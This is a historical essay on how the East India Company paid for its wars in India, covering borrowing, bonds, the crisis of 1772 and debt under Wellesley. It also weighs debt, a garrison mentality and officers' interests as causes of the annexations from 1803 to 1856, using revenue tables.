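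Roy also thinks the landlords resisted little because they gained secure titles and courts to defend them. Islam disagrees. He argues that they accepted the settlement's principle but hated its detailed terms, and obstructed it until the government dealt with their grievances, though they did not raise an army against it.

Most of the growth in Bengal's revenue came before the settlement of 1793, so the settlement cannot explain it. Roy says revenue had passed £5 million about twenty-five years after the Company took over, which would be around 1790. He treats the settlement as the end of a process that began about 1770, when the Company started to set up courts and make land easier to sell. The settlement fixed the revenue demand, so its main value to the Company was a predictable income, which also reassured its lenders.

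New intermediaries soon appeared. The Raja of Burdwan let out his estate on perpetual leases, his leaseholders did the same, and Islam counts nine or ten levels of intermediaries in some places. The estate still owed the Company as much as before, and none of these people supplied the Company's cavalry.

### Mysore, and the case against Roy

The historians Burton Stein and C. A. Bayly thought the Company and its rivals had more in common than Roy allows. In *State Formation and Economy Reconsidered*, Stein (1985) complained that historians had treated British rule as completely different from every earlier Indian state, and he saw late eighteenth-century Mysore as an early fiscal-military state. In *The crisis of the Indian state, 1780–1820*, Bayly (2008) points out that Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs could also combine cash and men flexibly.

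Roy's own figures for Mysore support this argument. Its revenue rose from about £0.8 million in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792 because of Tipu's conquests, and its army more than doubled between 1767 and 1790. For about twenty years, conquest raised revenue and revenue paid for a larger army there too. Tipu gave his infantry uniforms, officers and training manuals, and issued detailed regulations for taking over trades and making direct agreements with cultivators.

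Roy doubts that the regulations changed much. They are full of threats against officials whom Tipu clearly did not trust, and he could not remove the hereditary village officers who had to carry them out. The doubt is reasonable, though Roy admits that any estimate of their effect is guesswork. He also objects that the term "military fiscalism" explains nothing if it describes both winners and losers. That seems too strong, since two states can follow the same policy and one can lose because it is smaller or has more enemies. In 1792 Mysore had about a third of the revenue that the Company had in 1800, and it had just lost a war against the Company, the Marathas and the Nizam together.

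The Company's break with older practice was also far from complete. Stein cites 1806 records from the Ceded Districts in the south, where village servants, Brahmans, headmen and others held some 2.6 million of about 6 million cultivated acres as inam, or tax-free land. The reforms Roy describes in Bengal had no exact counterpart there.

The Marathas fit Roy's argument better. In 1780 the Peshwa's income was perhaps £4–5 million, more than the Company had collected in 1764. His income then shrank while the Company's grew, which is hard to explain if he was as good as the Company at turning revenue into soldiers. Land grants and independent commanders could explain the difference.

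### Bankers and luck

The historian William Dalrymple gives much more weight to Indian bankers. In Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, he argues that once Indian armies had caught up with European methods, success depended on who could raise ready money. Bankers from Benares and the west coast sent agents with the Company and its troops to supply cash. The Company's army grew from 115,000 men in 1798 to 155,000 within a few years.

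Dalrymple contrasts Bengal's yearly surplus of 25 million rupees with the 1.2 million that Sindhia netted from Malwa. The comparison understates Sindhia's revenue, since Malwa was only his home base and he also held rich districts around Agra and Aligarh until 1803.

Roy replies that bankers lend to states whose finances already look sound, so their support is more a result of success than a cause of it. He is probably right about 1803, when the Company could offer Bengal's surplus as security. But it had no such surplus in 1757. The Jagat Seths, the greatest banking family in Bengal, had turned against the nawab after he demanded 30 million rupees and struck the head of the house for refusing. By Dalrymple's account, they raised the money that brought Clive north to Plassey. So bankers helped the Company get the revenue that later made it a safe borrower. Roy's later book, *An Economic History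 of India 1707–1857*, is compatible with this, since it treats taxation as the weakness of Indian states and business as a strength of the Indian economy.

The Company was also lucky. The Afghan army that defeated the Marathas at Panipat then mutinied and had to leave Delhi, so both main contenders for northern India had suffered setbacks shortly before the Company acquired the Diwani in 1765. This luck helps explain how the Company gained Bengal, but not why Bengal's revenue then doubled.

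The Company still lost battles while it held Bengal, but Bengal's revenue allowed it to fight again. In January 1779 Mahadji Sindhia surrounded and defeated a Company army near Pune, and in 1780 Haidar Ali and Tipu wiped out a force of 3,800 men at Pollilur, in the south. The Peshwa was less able to recover from defeat because debt payments took about a third of his net income in the 1760s, after Panipat.

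## How did the Company pay for wars before the conquered land paid anything?

The Company borrowed the money, mostly in India and usually at 8 to 12 per cent a year. In January 1767 the directors drew up a rough balance for 1754 to 1766, which Michael Mann reproduces in *From Ledger to Budget*. Military operations cost £8.51 million, not counting what the Company owed for royal troops and warships, and revenues brought in £6.35 million. Revenues therefore fell about £2.2 million short of the cost of military operations alone, though the Company held the Diwani for only the last year or so of that period.

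### What the ledgers left out

Nobody could have worked out from the Company's books whether these wars were profitable, because the London office never drew up a general balance sheet and Calcutta scattered its military costs across the ledger. Clive's expedition to recover Calcutta in 1757 appears in one place as exactly £1 million and in another as £1,223,439. Mann puts the military spending recorded for 1757–61 at about £3.5 million. He thinks officials also borrowed from local merchants, but he found no record of those loans in the ledgers.

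Calcutta's accounts once omitted more than £200,000 of interest. When the accountant in London calculated the missing sum, the Calcutta council replied that it was astonished so many accountants had overlooked it. Mann suspects that officials used the military account to hide private dealings, because London could not check the round sums they entered there. Officials in Calcutta blamed a shortage of staff. Both explanations may be true, and either way the directors learned how much they owed too late to do anything about it.

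### Bonds and bills

The presidencies raised most of their loans by selling bonds. Buyers could resell these bonds, and the resale price showed how far lenders trusted the government. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, Bengal bonds that paid 6 per cent were selling at 21 per cent below face value in June 1798. Someone who paid 79 rupees for a 100-rupee bond earned about 7.6 per cent a year.

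A treasury short of coin could also issue interest-bearing paper. In 1785 John Macpherson, the acting governor-general, reported that the government owed its army more than 50 lakhs of rupees. According to Banerjea, Macpherson paid the troops with the cash he had and dealt with the shortage of coin by issuing certificates at 8 per cent interest.

Bills of exchange moved the debt to London. A Company servant who wanted to send his savings home paid rupees into the Calcutta treasury and received a bill, which ordered the directors in London to pay him in sterling some months later. Calcutta got the cash at once, and the directors had to raise the sterling by selling Indian goods.

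### The crisis of 1772

These bills were a major cause of the crisis of 1772. Officials in Calcutta ignored the exchange rates the directors had set and sold more bills than the directors had agreed to. In 1767 the Company's accountants had already calculated a deficit of £1.64 million in London, or more than £5.2 million including debts in India. By 1769 the Company also held £2.8 million of unsold goods. In the spring of 1771 nobody at head office knew that another £1 million of bills was on its way.

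Parliament's £1.4 million loan saved the Company from bankruptcy but did little to change how the presidencies borrowed. Mann notes that the Company's managers had always treated the Indian debt as a matter for the overseas branches, and that for years after the crisis Parliament cared mainly about whether the Company could pay its bills in London.

Bengal reduced its own debt for a while, from about £2.1 million in 1773–74 to £1 million in 1776–77. Warren Hastings took the credit, but Mill, whom Banerjea quotes with approval, thought the relief came from temporary sources. Hastings had stopped the emperor's tribute, sold two of the emperor's districts to the ruler of Awadh for 50 lakhs, and charged the same ruler 40 lakhs for the use of Company troops against his neighbours, the Rohillas. Some of the relief also came from the bills that had caused the crisis, because the cash they raised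 had stayed in Calcutta while London had to repay it.

The wars with the Marathas and Mysore then pushed the debt up again. In February 1784 the directors told the Commons that their bonded debt in India was over £4 million and that interest on the Indian debt, at 9 per cent, came to £711,248 a year. That much interest implies a debt of about £7.9 million. A year later ministers put the Company's debts in India at no less than £8 million, so the directors had probably included the interest on debts other than bonds.

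### Dundas and the India Budget

In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control to supervise the Company. Henry Dundas, its leading member, wanted to replace the Indian debt with cheaper debt in London. Under his plan of 1785, a bondholder in India would exchange his bond for a bill on London at a fixed rate. The Company would pay him 5 per cent interest in London and later repay him from its profits on tea. It expected those profits to grow because Parliament had just cut the tea duty from 120 to 12½ per cent.

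Bondholders had little reason to accept, because they would lose several per cent a year in interest and the exchange rates favoured the Company. Nathaniel Smith, the Company's deputy chairman, warned that the plan could work only if India stayed at peace. War with Mysore began in 1790, and figures that reached London the next year showed that the presidencies had borrowed more. In 1793 the government tried again, hoping to reduce the debt from £7 million to £2 million, but Richard Wellesley's wars ended that attempt.

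Dundas was more successful with the India Budget, a yearly speech in which he presented the Company's Indian accounts to the Commons. *Trade and Finance in the Bengal Presidency 1793-1833* (Tripathi 1954) dates the first to May 1788, while Banerjea dates it to 1789. Tripathi considers these budgets half guesswork and half old statistics. In February 1793, for example, Dundas forecast a surplus of £1.725 million before interest. He based his case on the three years before the Mysore war and left out the war years.

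The budgets probably made it easier for the Company to borrow, since a minister now vouched for its accounts every year. In 1806 a former minister was still proposing a parliamentary guarantee of the Indian debt as a new measure, so Mann's claim that the British state guaranteed this debt seems too strong for the period of the wars.

### Who lent the money

In the 1750s the leading lenders were Bengal's own trading and banking houses. Tripathi finds that between 1793 and 1833 the Bengal government's most important loans came from private British lenders, mostly current or former Company servants. They often lent through agency houses, Calcutta firms that invested their clients' money in trade, plantations and government loans. The Company paid its servants partly from land tax, borrowed some of their savings, and then paid them interest from land tax as well.

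This was a small market. If the government raised its interest rate, it drew money away from the agency houses. If trade went badly, the houses sold their government bonds, making it harder for the government to sell new ones. In 1801 Henry Tucker, the accountant-general of Bengal, warned that a sudden emergency left the government at the mercy of people with capital, and that sometimes Calcutta did not have enough capital to lend at all. He proposed a bank, and the Bank of Calcutta opened a few years later. It became the Bank of Bengal in 1809, but its charter allowed it to lend the government only five lakhs of rupees, or about £60,000, which would have covered little of the cost of a war.

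Roy finds that the Company raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India, although credit cost about half as much in England, seemingly because Britain was at war for most of these years and its government was already borrowing heavily in London. Roy concludes that the Company and its Indian rivals were competing for money in the same market. Tripathi's evidence on the lenders weakens this conclusion, since a Company official with savings to invest was unlikely to lend them to Sindhia. During their second and third wars with the Company, the Maratha states raised money by mortgaging the right to make land grants.

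### The debt under Wellesley

Roy calculates that the Company's interest-bearing debt was 120 per cent of its yearly revenue in 1793, over 300 per cent in 1809 and 200 per cent in 1833. Other figures from the period show a smaller rise. The table below gives debt and revenue in millions of pounds. The figures for the first three dates come from a speech in Hansard. The 1809 debt is from Banerjea, and I compare it with the revenue and interest for 1809–10 in the accounts laid before Parliament.

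| April | Indian debt | Revenue | Debt as % of revenue | Interest as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | 7.36 | 8.29 | 89 | 6.3 |
| 1798 | 11.03 | 8.06 | 137 | 7.5 |
| 1806 | 27.72 | 14.28 | 194 | 12.8 |
| 1809 | 30.88 | 16.47 | 187 | 13.1 |

Roy's ratio for 1793 is close to what Banerjea's figures would give, since Banerjea puts the debt at £9.14 million in April 1792. Roy's ratio for 1809 is much harder to explain, because adding the £6 million or so that the Company owed in Europe would raise the figure in the table only to about 225 per cent. The true ratio probably doubled between 1793 and 1809, which is still a large increase given that the Company's revenue also doubled.

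The Company took on this debt to pay for trade as well as war. By Banerjea's figures, the Indian debt rose by £21.7 million between 1792 and 1809, while the Company's total spending on government, war and interest exceeded its revenue by only about £5 million. The Company spent much of the rest on trade. In June 1798, soon after he arrived, Wellesley complained that the Company's growing purchases of goods represented "not the surplus revenue, but the increased debt of India."

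War may still have caused a quarter of the debt or more, because the army used up revenue that could have bought cargoes, and the Company borrowed to keep buying them. It would have needed fewer loans for the same wars if it had stopped buying goods. The yearly deficits also grew as the Maratha war went on, from £1.43 million in 1803–04 to £3.15 million in 1806–07.

The price of the Company's bonds rose under Wellesley even as he borrowed more. The discount on 6 per cent bonds fell from 21 per cent in 1798 to 8¼ per cent in 1805. By July 1805 the government had paid off all its 12 per cent bonds, and its 10 per cent bonds were selling for slightly more than their face value. Lenders evidently did not expect the Company to default. But when Cornwallis replaced Wellesley that summer, he found the troops' pay badly in arrears and hardly knew how he would pay for another campaign.

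### Was the Company insolvent?

The Commons debated these debts in July 1806. Lord Morpeth presented the accounts, which showed an average deficit of about £2 million a year during the war, and recommended spending less. Some members called the Company insolvent. Philip Francis, a former member of the Bengal council and longtime critic of the Company's governors, asked whether a shortage of money had forced India's government to make peace with Holkar, a Maratha ruler.

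Sir Arthur Wellesley, the governor-general's brother and the future Duke of Wellington, accepted Morpeth's figures but thought the deficit reasonable for a war on that scale. He admitted that after three years of fighting in India it was "not very easy to procure money on loan," though he did not believe this had dictated the peace. He valued the Company's assets in India at about £18 million, and its forts, houses and warehouses at another £10 million. The total was roughly equal to the debt, but he told the House not to rely on the valuation.

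Lord Castlereagh had been responsible for Indian affairs in the previous government, so he was partly defending himself when he described the Company's finances in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 18 July 1806*. He set debts of £28.5 million and shareholders' capital of £7.8 million against assets of £34.9 million, which left the Company £1.4 million short. He expected the gap to widen when later accounts arrived. But he thought it absurd to treat the Company like a bank that had to repay everyone at once, and compared it to a manufacturer who could not turn the capital in his machinery into cash. If Parliament ever took over India, he argued, it would also have to take over the debts that had paid for India's defence.

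Castlereagh was right that the Company could pay its interest, and for a government that is usually what matters. His comparison with a manufacturer is less convincing. A good part of the Company's assets was money it said the British government owed it, and he conceded that some of these claims might fail. Holders of about £17 million of the Indian debt could also choose to be paid in Europe. Castlereagh expected them to claim only £7 million there, but bills payable in London had brought the Company down in 1772.

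The Company's defenders disagreed about what the loans had paid for. Judging by Sir Arthur's figures, about £6 million had gone into trade and other expenses for London between 1793 and 1804. Castlereagh divided the net increase in debt since 1793, £19.5 million, into £8.1 million for trade, £6.9 million for the territories and £4.5 million for expenses that he said the British government should repay. Charles Grant, a former chairman of the Company, produced an account in which India had received slightly more from Europe over the previous seven years than it had sent. Castlereagh could not reconcile the accounts and asked for a special committee.

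### How interest became a reason to want more revenue

Borrowing let the Company fight much larger wars than its spare revenue could have paid for. A government with £1 million to spare each year can spend £1 million a year on a war without borrowing. If it borrows at 10 per cent, that £1 million pays the yearly interest on £10 million, and at the English rate of 5 per cent it would pay the interest on £20 million. The Company could borrow with Bengal's land tax as security, so it could start spending before it had conquered any new land.

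The Company still had to pay interest after the war ended. In 1805–06 it expected to borrow £2.66 million to cover its deficit. Interest at 10 per cent would add about £266,000 a year to its costs until it repaid the loan. That was more than two-fifths of the £610,000 that Bengal's conquered provinces yielded after civil costs in 1809–10.

In estimates recorded in Hansard, Sir Arthur expected the gains since 1802–03 to bring in £1.20 million a year and the extra troops, officials and pensions to cost £1.18 million, leaving almost nothing to pay interest on the loans. He thought the Company would have a peacetime surplus of £740,000 after interest, on revenue of £14.7 million. In 1793 it had a surplus of £1.6 million on revenue of £8.3 million, though payments from the defeated Tipu Sultan had increased that year's income.

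The Company could not easily postpone the interest, because the law already ranked its creditors second only to the army. Castlereagh feared that another war would come before the Company reduced its debt, and that interest on new loans would then use up the surplus meant to repay the old ones.

Castlereagh preferred to reduce the interest rather than raise more land tax to pay it. He wanted to move £20 million of the debt to Europe. About £4 million would come from selling new Company stock, and Parliament would guarantee loans for the other £16 million. He reckoned this would save £800,000 a year, which was more than Bengal's conquered provinces yielded.

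## Did debt and army costs cause the annexations?

Debt and army costs played some part in most of the Company's large conquests after 1800, but they rarely explain one on their own. Money explains the annexation of Awadh in 1856 fairly well, but not the Burma war of 1824, which the Company began after one of its best financial years.

A deficit before a war proves little about the war's cause, because the Company ran deficits so often that many of its wars were bound to follow one. Better evidence comes from what the people in charge wrote about revenue before they acted, and from whether the land was worth taxing. Promises of revenue made after a war are weaker evidence, because by then a governor-general had to persuade London that the war had been worth the cost.

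These men also knew only roughly how much money they had. Peers, in *Between Mars and Mammon*, a history of the Company's armies between 1819 and 1835, reports that in 1825 the accountant-general of Madras had to base his estimates on accounts from three years earlier. Bengal's estimates in the 1820s were wrong by between 6 and 13 per cent. One governor-general of the period found financial discussions boring, and his successor found them confusing. Officials could tell when cash was running out, but they could hardly have calculated how much new land they needed to balance the budget.

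### Burma, 1824–26

Lord Amherst reached Calcutta as governor-general in 1823 with instructions from the directors to spend less, pay off debt and avoid taking territory. Interest rates were low and lenders seemed to have plenty of capital. Officials expected a surplus and were arguing about how to use it. Holt Mackenzie, who ran the financial department in Bengal, wanted to cut internal customs duties there from 7.5 to 2.5 per cent, while the directors wanted to repay debt. A government desperate for revenue would not have been discussing a tax cut of that size.

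Peers also looked for a commercial motive and found none. Burma's main attraction was teak, but Indian shipbuilding was depressed. A Calcutta merchant who hoped to trade in Burma noted that his colleagues expected little from it. British interest in an overland route to China came later. The frontier offered no secure land revenue either, and the British at first planned to demand an indemnity for the cost of the war but no territory.

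The Company took Assam, Arakan and Tenasserim in 1826, after two years of very expensive fighting. The cost may have made the British demand more when they negotiated peace. If so, the cost helps explain the annexations, though not the decision to fight.

The two empires had quarrelled over their border for decades. Burma had conquered Arakan in 1785, and thousands of refugees had fled into Bengal, where some of them launched raids into Burmese territory. In September 1823 Burmese troops attacked a small British garrison on Shapuri, an island in the river between the two countries. Earlier governors-general had ignored similar trouble. Amherst also hoped to avoid a war, so he wrote to the Burmese court in terms that let it blame a local official.

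The officials around him kept pressing the issue. British India had been at peace for six years, and they feared that Indians would see restraint as weakness and rebel. One thought it best to settle the dispute "now when we have nothing else to do." They also expected the war to last about two months.

### The two Maratha wars

The war of 1803 began after the Peshwa, driven from his capital by a rival, accepted Company troops and ceded land to pay for them. Sindhia and another Maratha ruler, the Raja of Berar, would not accept the arrangement. In July 1803, Richard Wellesley instructed Lord Lake to destroy Sindhia's French-officered army, move the Company's frontier to the Jumna and take custody of the Mughal emperor.

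The Company was already borrowing heavily, and the Doab was good farmland. Sindhia's French commander paid his troops from districts there, so taking those districts would both deprive the enemy of an army's pay and give the money to the Company, much as Clive had hoped to do in Bengal. But this does not show that Wellesley went to war to pay the Company's debts. Lenders were still buying its bonds, and an immediate peace would have helped the treasury more than a campaign.

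The war of 1817–18 grew out of a campaign against the Pindaris, who had raided Company districts in 1816. The governor-general, the Marquess of Hastings (no close relation of Warren Hastings), had written privately soon after he arrived that the British should make themselves "paramount in effect" over the Indian states. During the campaign the Peshwa and other Maratha rulers turned on the Company, which then annexed most of the Peshwa's territory.

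Hastings did use land and treaties to improve the accounts. According to Peers, he borrowed two and a half crores of rupees, about £2.5 million, from the ruler of Awadh in three loans. Hastings called the loans voluntary, but one observer called one of them an "abominable extortion". He then cancelled a debt of one crore by giving the ruler land that the Company had taken from Nepal, much of it poor or full of people who would pay tax only when forced. He also pressed the Nizam of Hyderabad to pay the British the tribute he had formerly paid the Marathas.

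After the war many people expected the new territory to make Bombay financially independent. Hastings promised the Company's chairman "a great surplus", but Mountstuart Elphinstone, who surveyed the conquered land, thought years of fighting had left it too desolate to recover quickly. These forecasts show that officials valued the revenue once they had the land, but they are poor evidence of why Hastings fought, particularly since his predecessor, Lord Minto, had left the government's credit in good order. Bombay's long dependence on Bengal gave Hastings a financial motive for taking the Peshwa's land, but his other motives, stopping the Pindari raids and gaining supremacy, are better documented.

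### Sindh, the Punjab and Awadh

By 1843 the Afghan war had put the treasury into deficit again. Sindh, on the lower Indus, was mostly dry country and a strange choice for a government in search of quick revenue. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general, wanted control of the river and a success to set against the disaster in Afghanistan, and he was prepared to give up cash for strategic positions. Before going to war with the amirs, Sindh's rulers, he tried to impose treaties that would have excused them from paying tribute in return for places such as Karachi. The treaties would also have given some of the amirs' land to a neighbouring ally.

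Sir Charles Napier, who commanded the troops, hoped that irrigation would eventually make Sindh profitable. In his journal, before the seizure, he called it "a very advantageous, useful, humane piece of rascality." He received tens of thousands of pounds in prize money. James Outram, the Company's political agent, opposed the annexation and gave his own share away.

The treasury was still in difficulty when Lord Dalhousie annexed the Punjab in 1849. After a first war with the Sikh state, the Company had stationed troops at Lahore in return for a promised 22 lakhs a year. A revolt at Multan in 1848 grew into a second war. In his proclamation of annexation, Dalhousie complained that Lahore had not paid the subsidy or repaid its loans, and he told London that the province would become profitable in time.

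But the Sikh army had been the most dangerous opponent the Company faced in India, and Dalhousie did not believe there would be peace while the Sikh state survived. The Punjab also brought in less tax per square mile than any other territory in Roy's comparison. The unpaid subsidy gave Dalhousie a useful grievance, but he would probably have annexed the Punjab without it.

Dalhousie had no army to fear in Awadh. He justified the annexation of 1856 by the king's misgovernment, and British Residents had been reporting disorder for years. William Sleeman, an earlier Resident, thought the Company should take over the administration but spend all the revenue on Awadh's people and royal family. Dalhousie instead kept the surplus for the Company. After the annexation, he wrote privately that the Queen had gained five million subjects and £1.3 million of revenue.

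The treasury had been in deficit since 1853, and Awadh was rich. Dalhousie cared about the money before he took Awadh. In 1848 he wrote that absorbing dependent states whose rulers died without heirs would add to the treasury's resources. But the deficits came partly from public works, not only from the army.

| Case | Treasury beforehand | Revenue as a stated reason | Land | Other documented motive | Does fiscal pressure fit? |
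|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathas, 1803–05 | Heavy borrowing, but good credit | Secondary | Rich in the Doab | Sindhia's army; the Jumna frontier | In part |
| Marathas, 1817–18 | Credit sound; recent loans from Awadh | Mostly after the war | Much of it damaged | Pindari raids; supremacy | In part |
| Burma, 1824–26 | Surplus expected | No, apart from an indemnity | Poor | Border clashes; reputation | No |
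| Sindh, 1843 | Deficit | Hopes of later profit | Mostly dry | Control of the Indus; prestige | No |
| Punjab, 1849 | In difficulty | Unpaid subsidy and loans | Low revenue for its area | The Sikh army | In part |
| Awadh, 1856 | Deficit | Yes, alongside misgovernment | Rich | Misgovernment | Yes, with reservations |

The last three conclusions are less certain than the one on Burma. They rest mainly on official justifications and a few private remarks, and a governor-general who wanted revenue had good reason to leave that motive out of a proclamation.

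### Did the army's own cost drive expansion?

Roy notes that C. A. Bayly used the idea of military fiscalism to explain British expansion in India. On this view, the Company needed permanent revenue to maintain a permanent army, and it kept looking for that revenue beyond its borders, first through subsidies and then through land.

Awadh and the Carnatic in 1801 seem to support this, although both rulers were paying on time when the Company demanded their territory. The official attitude to new revenue seems to support it too. Peers quotes an official who wanted any extra revenue spent to "maintain the increased forces of which the necessity has been admitted." If the army absorbed new revenue in this way, annexation could never relieve the treasury for long.

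The army grew after the wars of 1814–18, with the three presidencies adding about 43,000 men between 1813–14 and 1822–23. By Peers's figures, the territory annexed in that period needed garrisons of about 51,000, so Bengal and Madras had to move troops from older stations. This is good evidence that conquest made the army more expensive, but weaker evidence that the expense caused the conquest, because most of the new troops were there to hold land the Company had already taken.

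Many officials believed that war in India could pay. Henry Tucker, who had managed Bengal's accounts, observed that such a war could end with "the accession of territory and revenue", unlike a European war that left borders unchanged. Peers thinks the windfalls after Plassey and Buxar sustained this belief long after experience should have weakened it. The belief would have made a war easier to approve even if nobody started one to raise money.

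The theory fits the years after the Burma war less well. The war had left the Company's finances in a bad state, and London pressed William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828, hard to cut spending. If deficits reliably led to conquest, the Company should have made a big annexation then. Bentinck mostly cut costs and annexed only small states such as Coorg. He took over the government of Mysore without annexing it.

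The army was not the only cause of the financial pressure. Between 1815 and 1823 civil spending rose by 46 per cent and military spending by only 8 per cent, though the two are hard to separate because some officers on military pay did civil jobs. By the end of the 1820s, interest was just under a tenth of the government's annual spending, so the debt was probably easier to service than it had been under Wellesley's immediate successors.

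Revenue alone doesn't explain the case of Travancore either. Its ruler collected more revenue per square mile than the ruler of Awadh, but the Company never annexed the state. Travancore gave the Company little military trouble, which suggests that it could be content with a regular subsidy from a peaceful state.

### The garrison state

In Peers's account, the British in India thought of themselves as a small garrison surrounded by people who might rebel at any time. Soldiers and civilians disagreed about much else but shared this fear, so they gave the army first claim on money and attention in peace as well as in war. Peers calls the result a "garrison state".

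Bayly argues that the cost of the army was a reason to expand. In Peers's account, officials cared about revenue chiefly because it paid for an army, and they wanted the army because they felt unsafe. Charles Metcalfe, one of the most influential of them, wrote that saving money had to come second to safety and power. The Marquess of Hastings held that the government should first decide how many troops India needed, then cut civil spending if the accounts failed to balance.

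The position of the troops supports this reading. The Company scattered its regiments in small garrisons across the interior, where they could watch the population and help collect tax by frightening villages that resisted. If it had instead concentrated them on the frontiers, where a foreign army might attack, that would have been better evidence that officials feared invasion more than revolt.

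Officials also talked about an "empire of opinion", meaning that a few thousand Europeans could rule India only while Indians believed the British would win any fight. A small insult on a remote border might therefore be dangerous, because people in Delhi or the Deccan would hear of it. In 1824 officials blamed unrest in several parts of India on news from Burma, though they had little evidence. Some suspected Russian involvement. Thomas Munro, the governor of Madras, saw the problem with this thinking. He wrote in 1826 that either the Company's neighbours were restless "or they make us so restless."

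This explanation fits Burma better than debt does. It also helps explain the annexation of the Punjab, where Dalhousie had much stronger grounds for fear than in Burma, and of Sindh, where Ellenborough wanted to repair British prestige. It explains little about the annexation of Awadh in 1856.

The theory's weakness is that it can seem to explain any war, because officials nearly always said they were in danger. It needs to explain why Minto and Hastings tolerated trouble on the Burmese border when Amherst's officials would not. Peers answers that the earlier governments had other wars in which to display their strength, whereas by 1824 the army had been idle for six years. But if a long peace made the British anxious enough to fight, it is odd that they waited from 1826 until 1839 to fight their next major war. A shortage of money and London's opposition probably explain some of the delay.

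Peers does not claim that militarism explains everything about British rule, and his evidence comes from a period when the army was especially influential. The same attitudes already existed under Wellesley, but that does not prove they had the same effect in 1803.

### Anxiety and opportunity

The historian Jon Wilson traces the Company's aggression to a time before it had large land revenue. In *India versus the East India Company* (History Today), he argues that Company officials lived in small, isolated groups and treated minor slights as serious threats. They thought they had to attack or be attacked, and they worried about looking weak when they returned to England.

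His clearest example is the war of 1686–90. Company officials in Bengal resented Mughal taxes on trade and suspected that an English rival had obtained better terms. The Company sent nineteen ships and six companies of soldiers, and the Mughals defeated them. At the time, the Company had no Bengal land tax to spend and no realistic hope of ruling an Indian province, so land revenue cannot have been what first made it willing to fight.

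The example also shows that anxiety alone explains little. The Company was just as nervous in 1690, when it lost, as it was later. Wilson thinks strong Indian states held it back until the 1740s, after the Persian invasion of 1739 had thrown Mughal politics into crisis. Later officials could use Bengal's revenue to act on the same fears.

Roy puts more weight on opportunity. He describes eighteenth-century northern India as a market for protection, in which militarily weak but taxable states paid a strong power to defend them against worse predators. The Afghans and Marathas were the main sellers in the 1750s, and the Company began selling protection later. On this view, the Company made deals and took advantage of openings, as its rivals did. It did not need a plan to conquer India, and the British political mainstream condemned conquest for at least thirty years after Plassey.

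Opportunism is a good explanation for the war of 1803, which followed the Peshwa's flight and request for help. It is a poor one for the war in Burma, since nobody there offered the Company a profitable deal. The British wrongly expected the people of Rangoon to welcome them and supply the army, but this led them to underestimate the war's difficulty rather than to start it.

### What officers stood to gain

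In peacetime, officers in India were promoted slowly and had fewer chances to earn prize money, their share of what the army captured. A subaltern wrote to his family in 1818 that a long peace would suit his employers but not an army "so exceedingly backward in promotion." War also brought lucrative appointments at Indian courts. One later governor-general gave little weight to British opinion in India because he detected in it "a certain desire to annex territory and increase officers."

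According to Peers, the prize fund from the Marquess of Hastings's campaigns in the Deccan was worth £2.13 million. Prize money on this scale gave officers a reason to want war. Disputes over how to divide the fund delayed payment for more than ten years, and the Company used the money interest-free in the meantime.

Officers could also defend their pay in peacetime. In Bengal they received a full field allowance, called batta, even in garrison. The directors ordered the Company to halve it at the three stations nearest Calcutta, which would have cut a lieutenant-colonel's pay from £92 a month to £74. Hastings delayed the order for years and sent it to a committee dominated by army officers. In 1823 the directors softened the cut and reorganised the regiments to create more senior posts. They now expected to save £6,000 a year, but the reorganisation cost £22,840.

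*The Company's Sword* (2022), a history of the Company's military politics, argues that white officers used the inequality between themselves and Indian soldiers to claim influence over the whole colonial project.

This influence did not necessarily extend to starting wars. The Burma war offered little plunder, and Sir Edward Paget, who commanded the army in India, doubted the plan. He warned that capturing Rangoon would not force the Burmese to give in and that the army would find "jungle, pestilence and famine". Civilian officials were at least as eager for the war as he was. Peers accepts that officers exaggerated threats for their own benefit, but he thinks they succeeded because the government was already inclined to believe them.

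Sindh gives the self-interest argument more support, since Napier pressed for the conquest and profited from it. But Ellenborough had his own reasons to back him, and Outram argued against the war even though he would have shared in the prize money.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The most useful records would be private letters and council minutes from the weeks before each war, compared with the cash in the treasury at the time. If the army's cost was the main cause, we would expect officials to have discussed arrears of pay or interest before they discussed the enemy, and to have preferred rich land and asked for it from the start. In a garrison state, we would expect them to have worried more about how a defeat or an insult looked to their Indian subjects, and to have gone to war even when it was likely to lose money. The case of Burma looks much more like the second pattern.

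Wilson's explanation from anxiety and Peers's from a garrison state are harder to separate, because officials would have talked of danger under either. Sudden alarm among a few isolated officials would support History Today's account of the Company's early wars, while fear that persisted in peacetime budgets, under governors with quite different opinions, would support Peers. The budgets of the 1820s do show this persistent fear. A historian could test the influence of officers by comparing the advice of men who expected promotion or prize money with that of colleagues who had nothing to gain.

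The most informative cases are those where fear and financial interest favored different decisions. In 1824 the Company went to war out of fear for British prestige, despite financial advice to stay at peace. In 1856 Dalhousie annexed Awadh, which posed no military threat but offered a large revenue. The Maratha wars are less helpful because Wellesley and Hastings could tell themselves that the same campaign would make the Company both safer and richer.

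## Did the conquests pay for themselves?

Taken together, the conquests raised the Company's revenue but did not reduce its debt. Between 1809–10 and 1826–27 its gross revenue in India rose by 42 per cent, while its spending there, before interest, rose by 56 per cent. The land that Awadh ceded in 1801 probably paid for itself, the Maratha war of 1817–18 may have too, and the first Burma war lost money by any reasonable count.

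### The account of 1830

The best evidence is an account of 1830 in the Journal of the House of Lords. It covers eighteen years and separates the land the Company already taxed in 1790 from everything it acquired later. These are some of its figures, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Gross revenue | Part from ceded and conquered provinces | Military charges | All charges and interest | Balance in India |
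|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1809–10 | 16.46 | 7.89 | 7.87 | 16.05 | +0.33 |
| 1813–14 | 17.23 | 8.33 | 7.04 | 15.27 | +1.86 |
| 1816–17 | 18.01 | 8.69 | 8.85 | 16.96 | +0.96 |
| 1818–19 | 19.39 | 9.80 | 10.45 | 19.34 | −0.04 |
| 1821–22 | 21.75 | 11.01 | 9.15 | 19.60 | +2.06 |
| 1822–23 | 23.12 | 10.72 | 8.41 | 19.91 | +3.09 |
| 1825–26 | 21.10 | 10.83 | 12.88 | 24.03 | −3.04 |
| 1826–27 | 23.33 | 11.49 | 11.31 | 23.27 | −0.05 |

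The balance also deducts the cost of St Helena, an island the Company ran as a port of call. It leaves out what the Company spent in London on governing India, which rose from £1.23 million to £2.43 million over the period.

In 1822–23 the Company had a surplus of £3.09 million in India. Three years later it had a deficit of almost the same size, because revenue had fallen by £2 million and the Burma war had helped push military charges up by £4.5 million.

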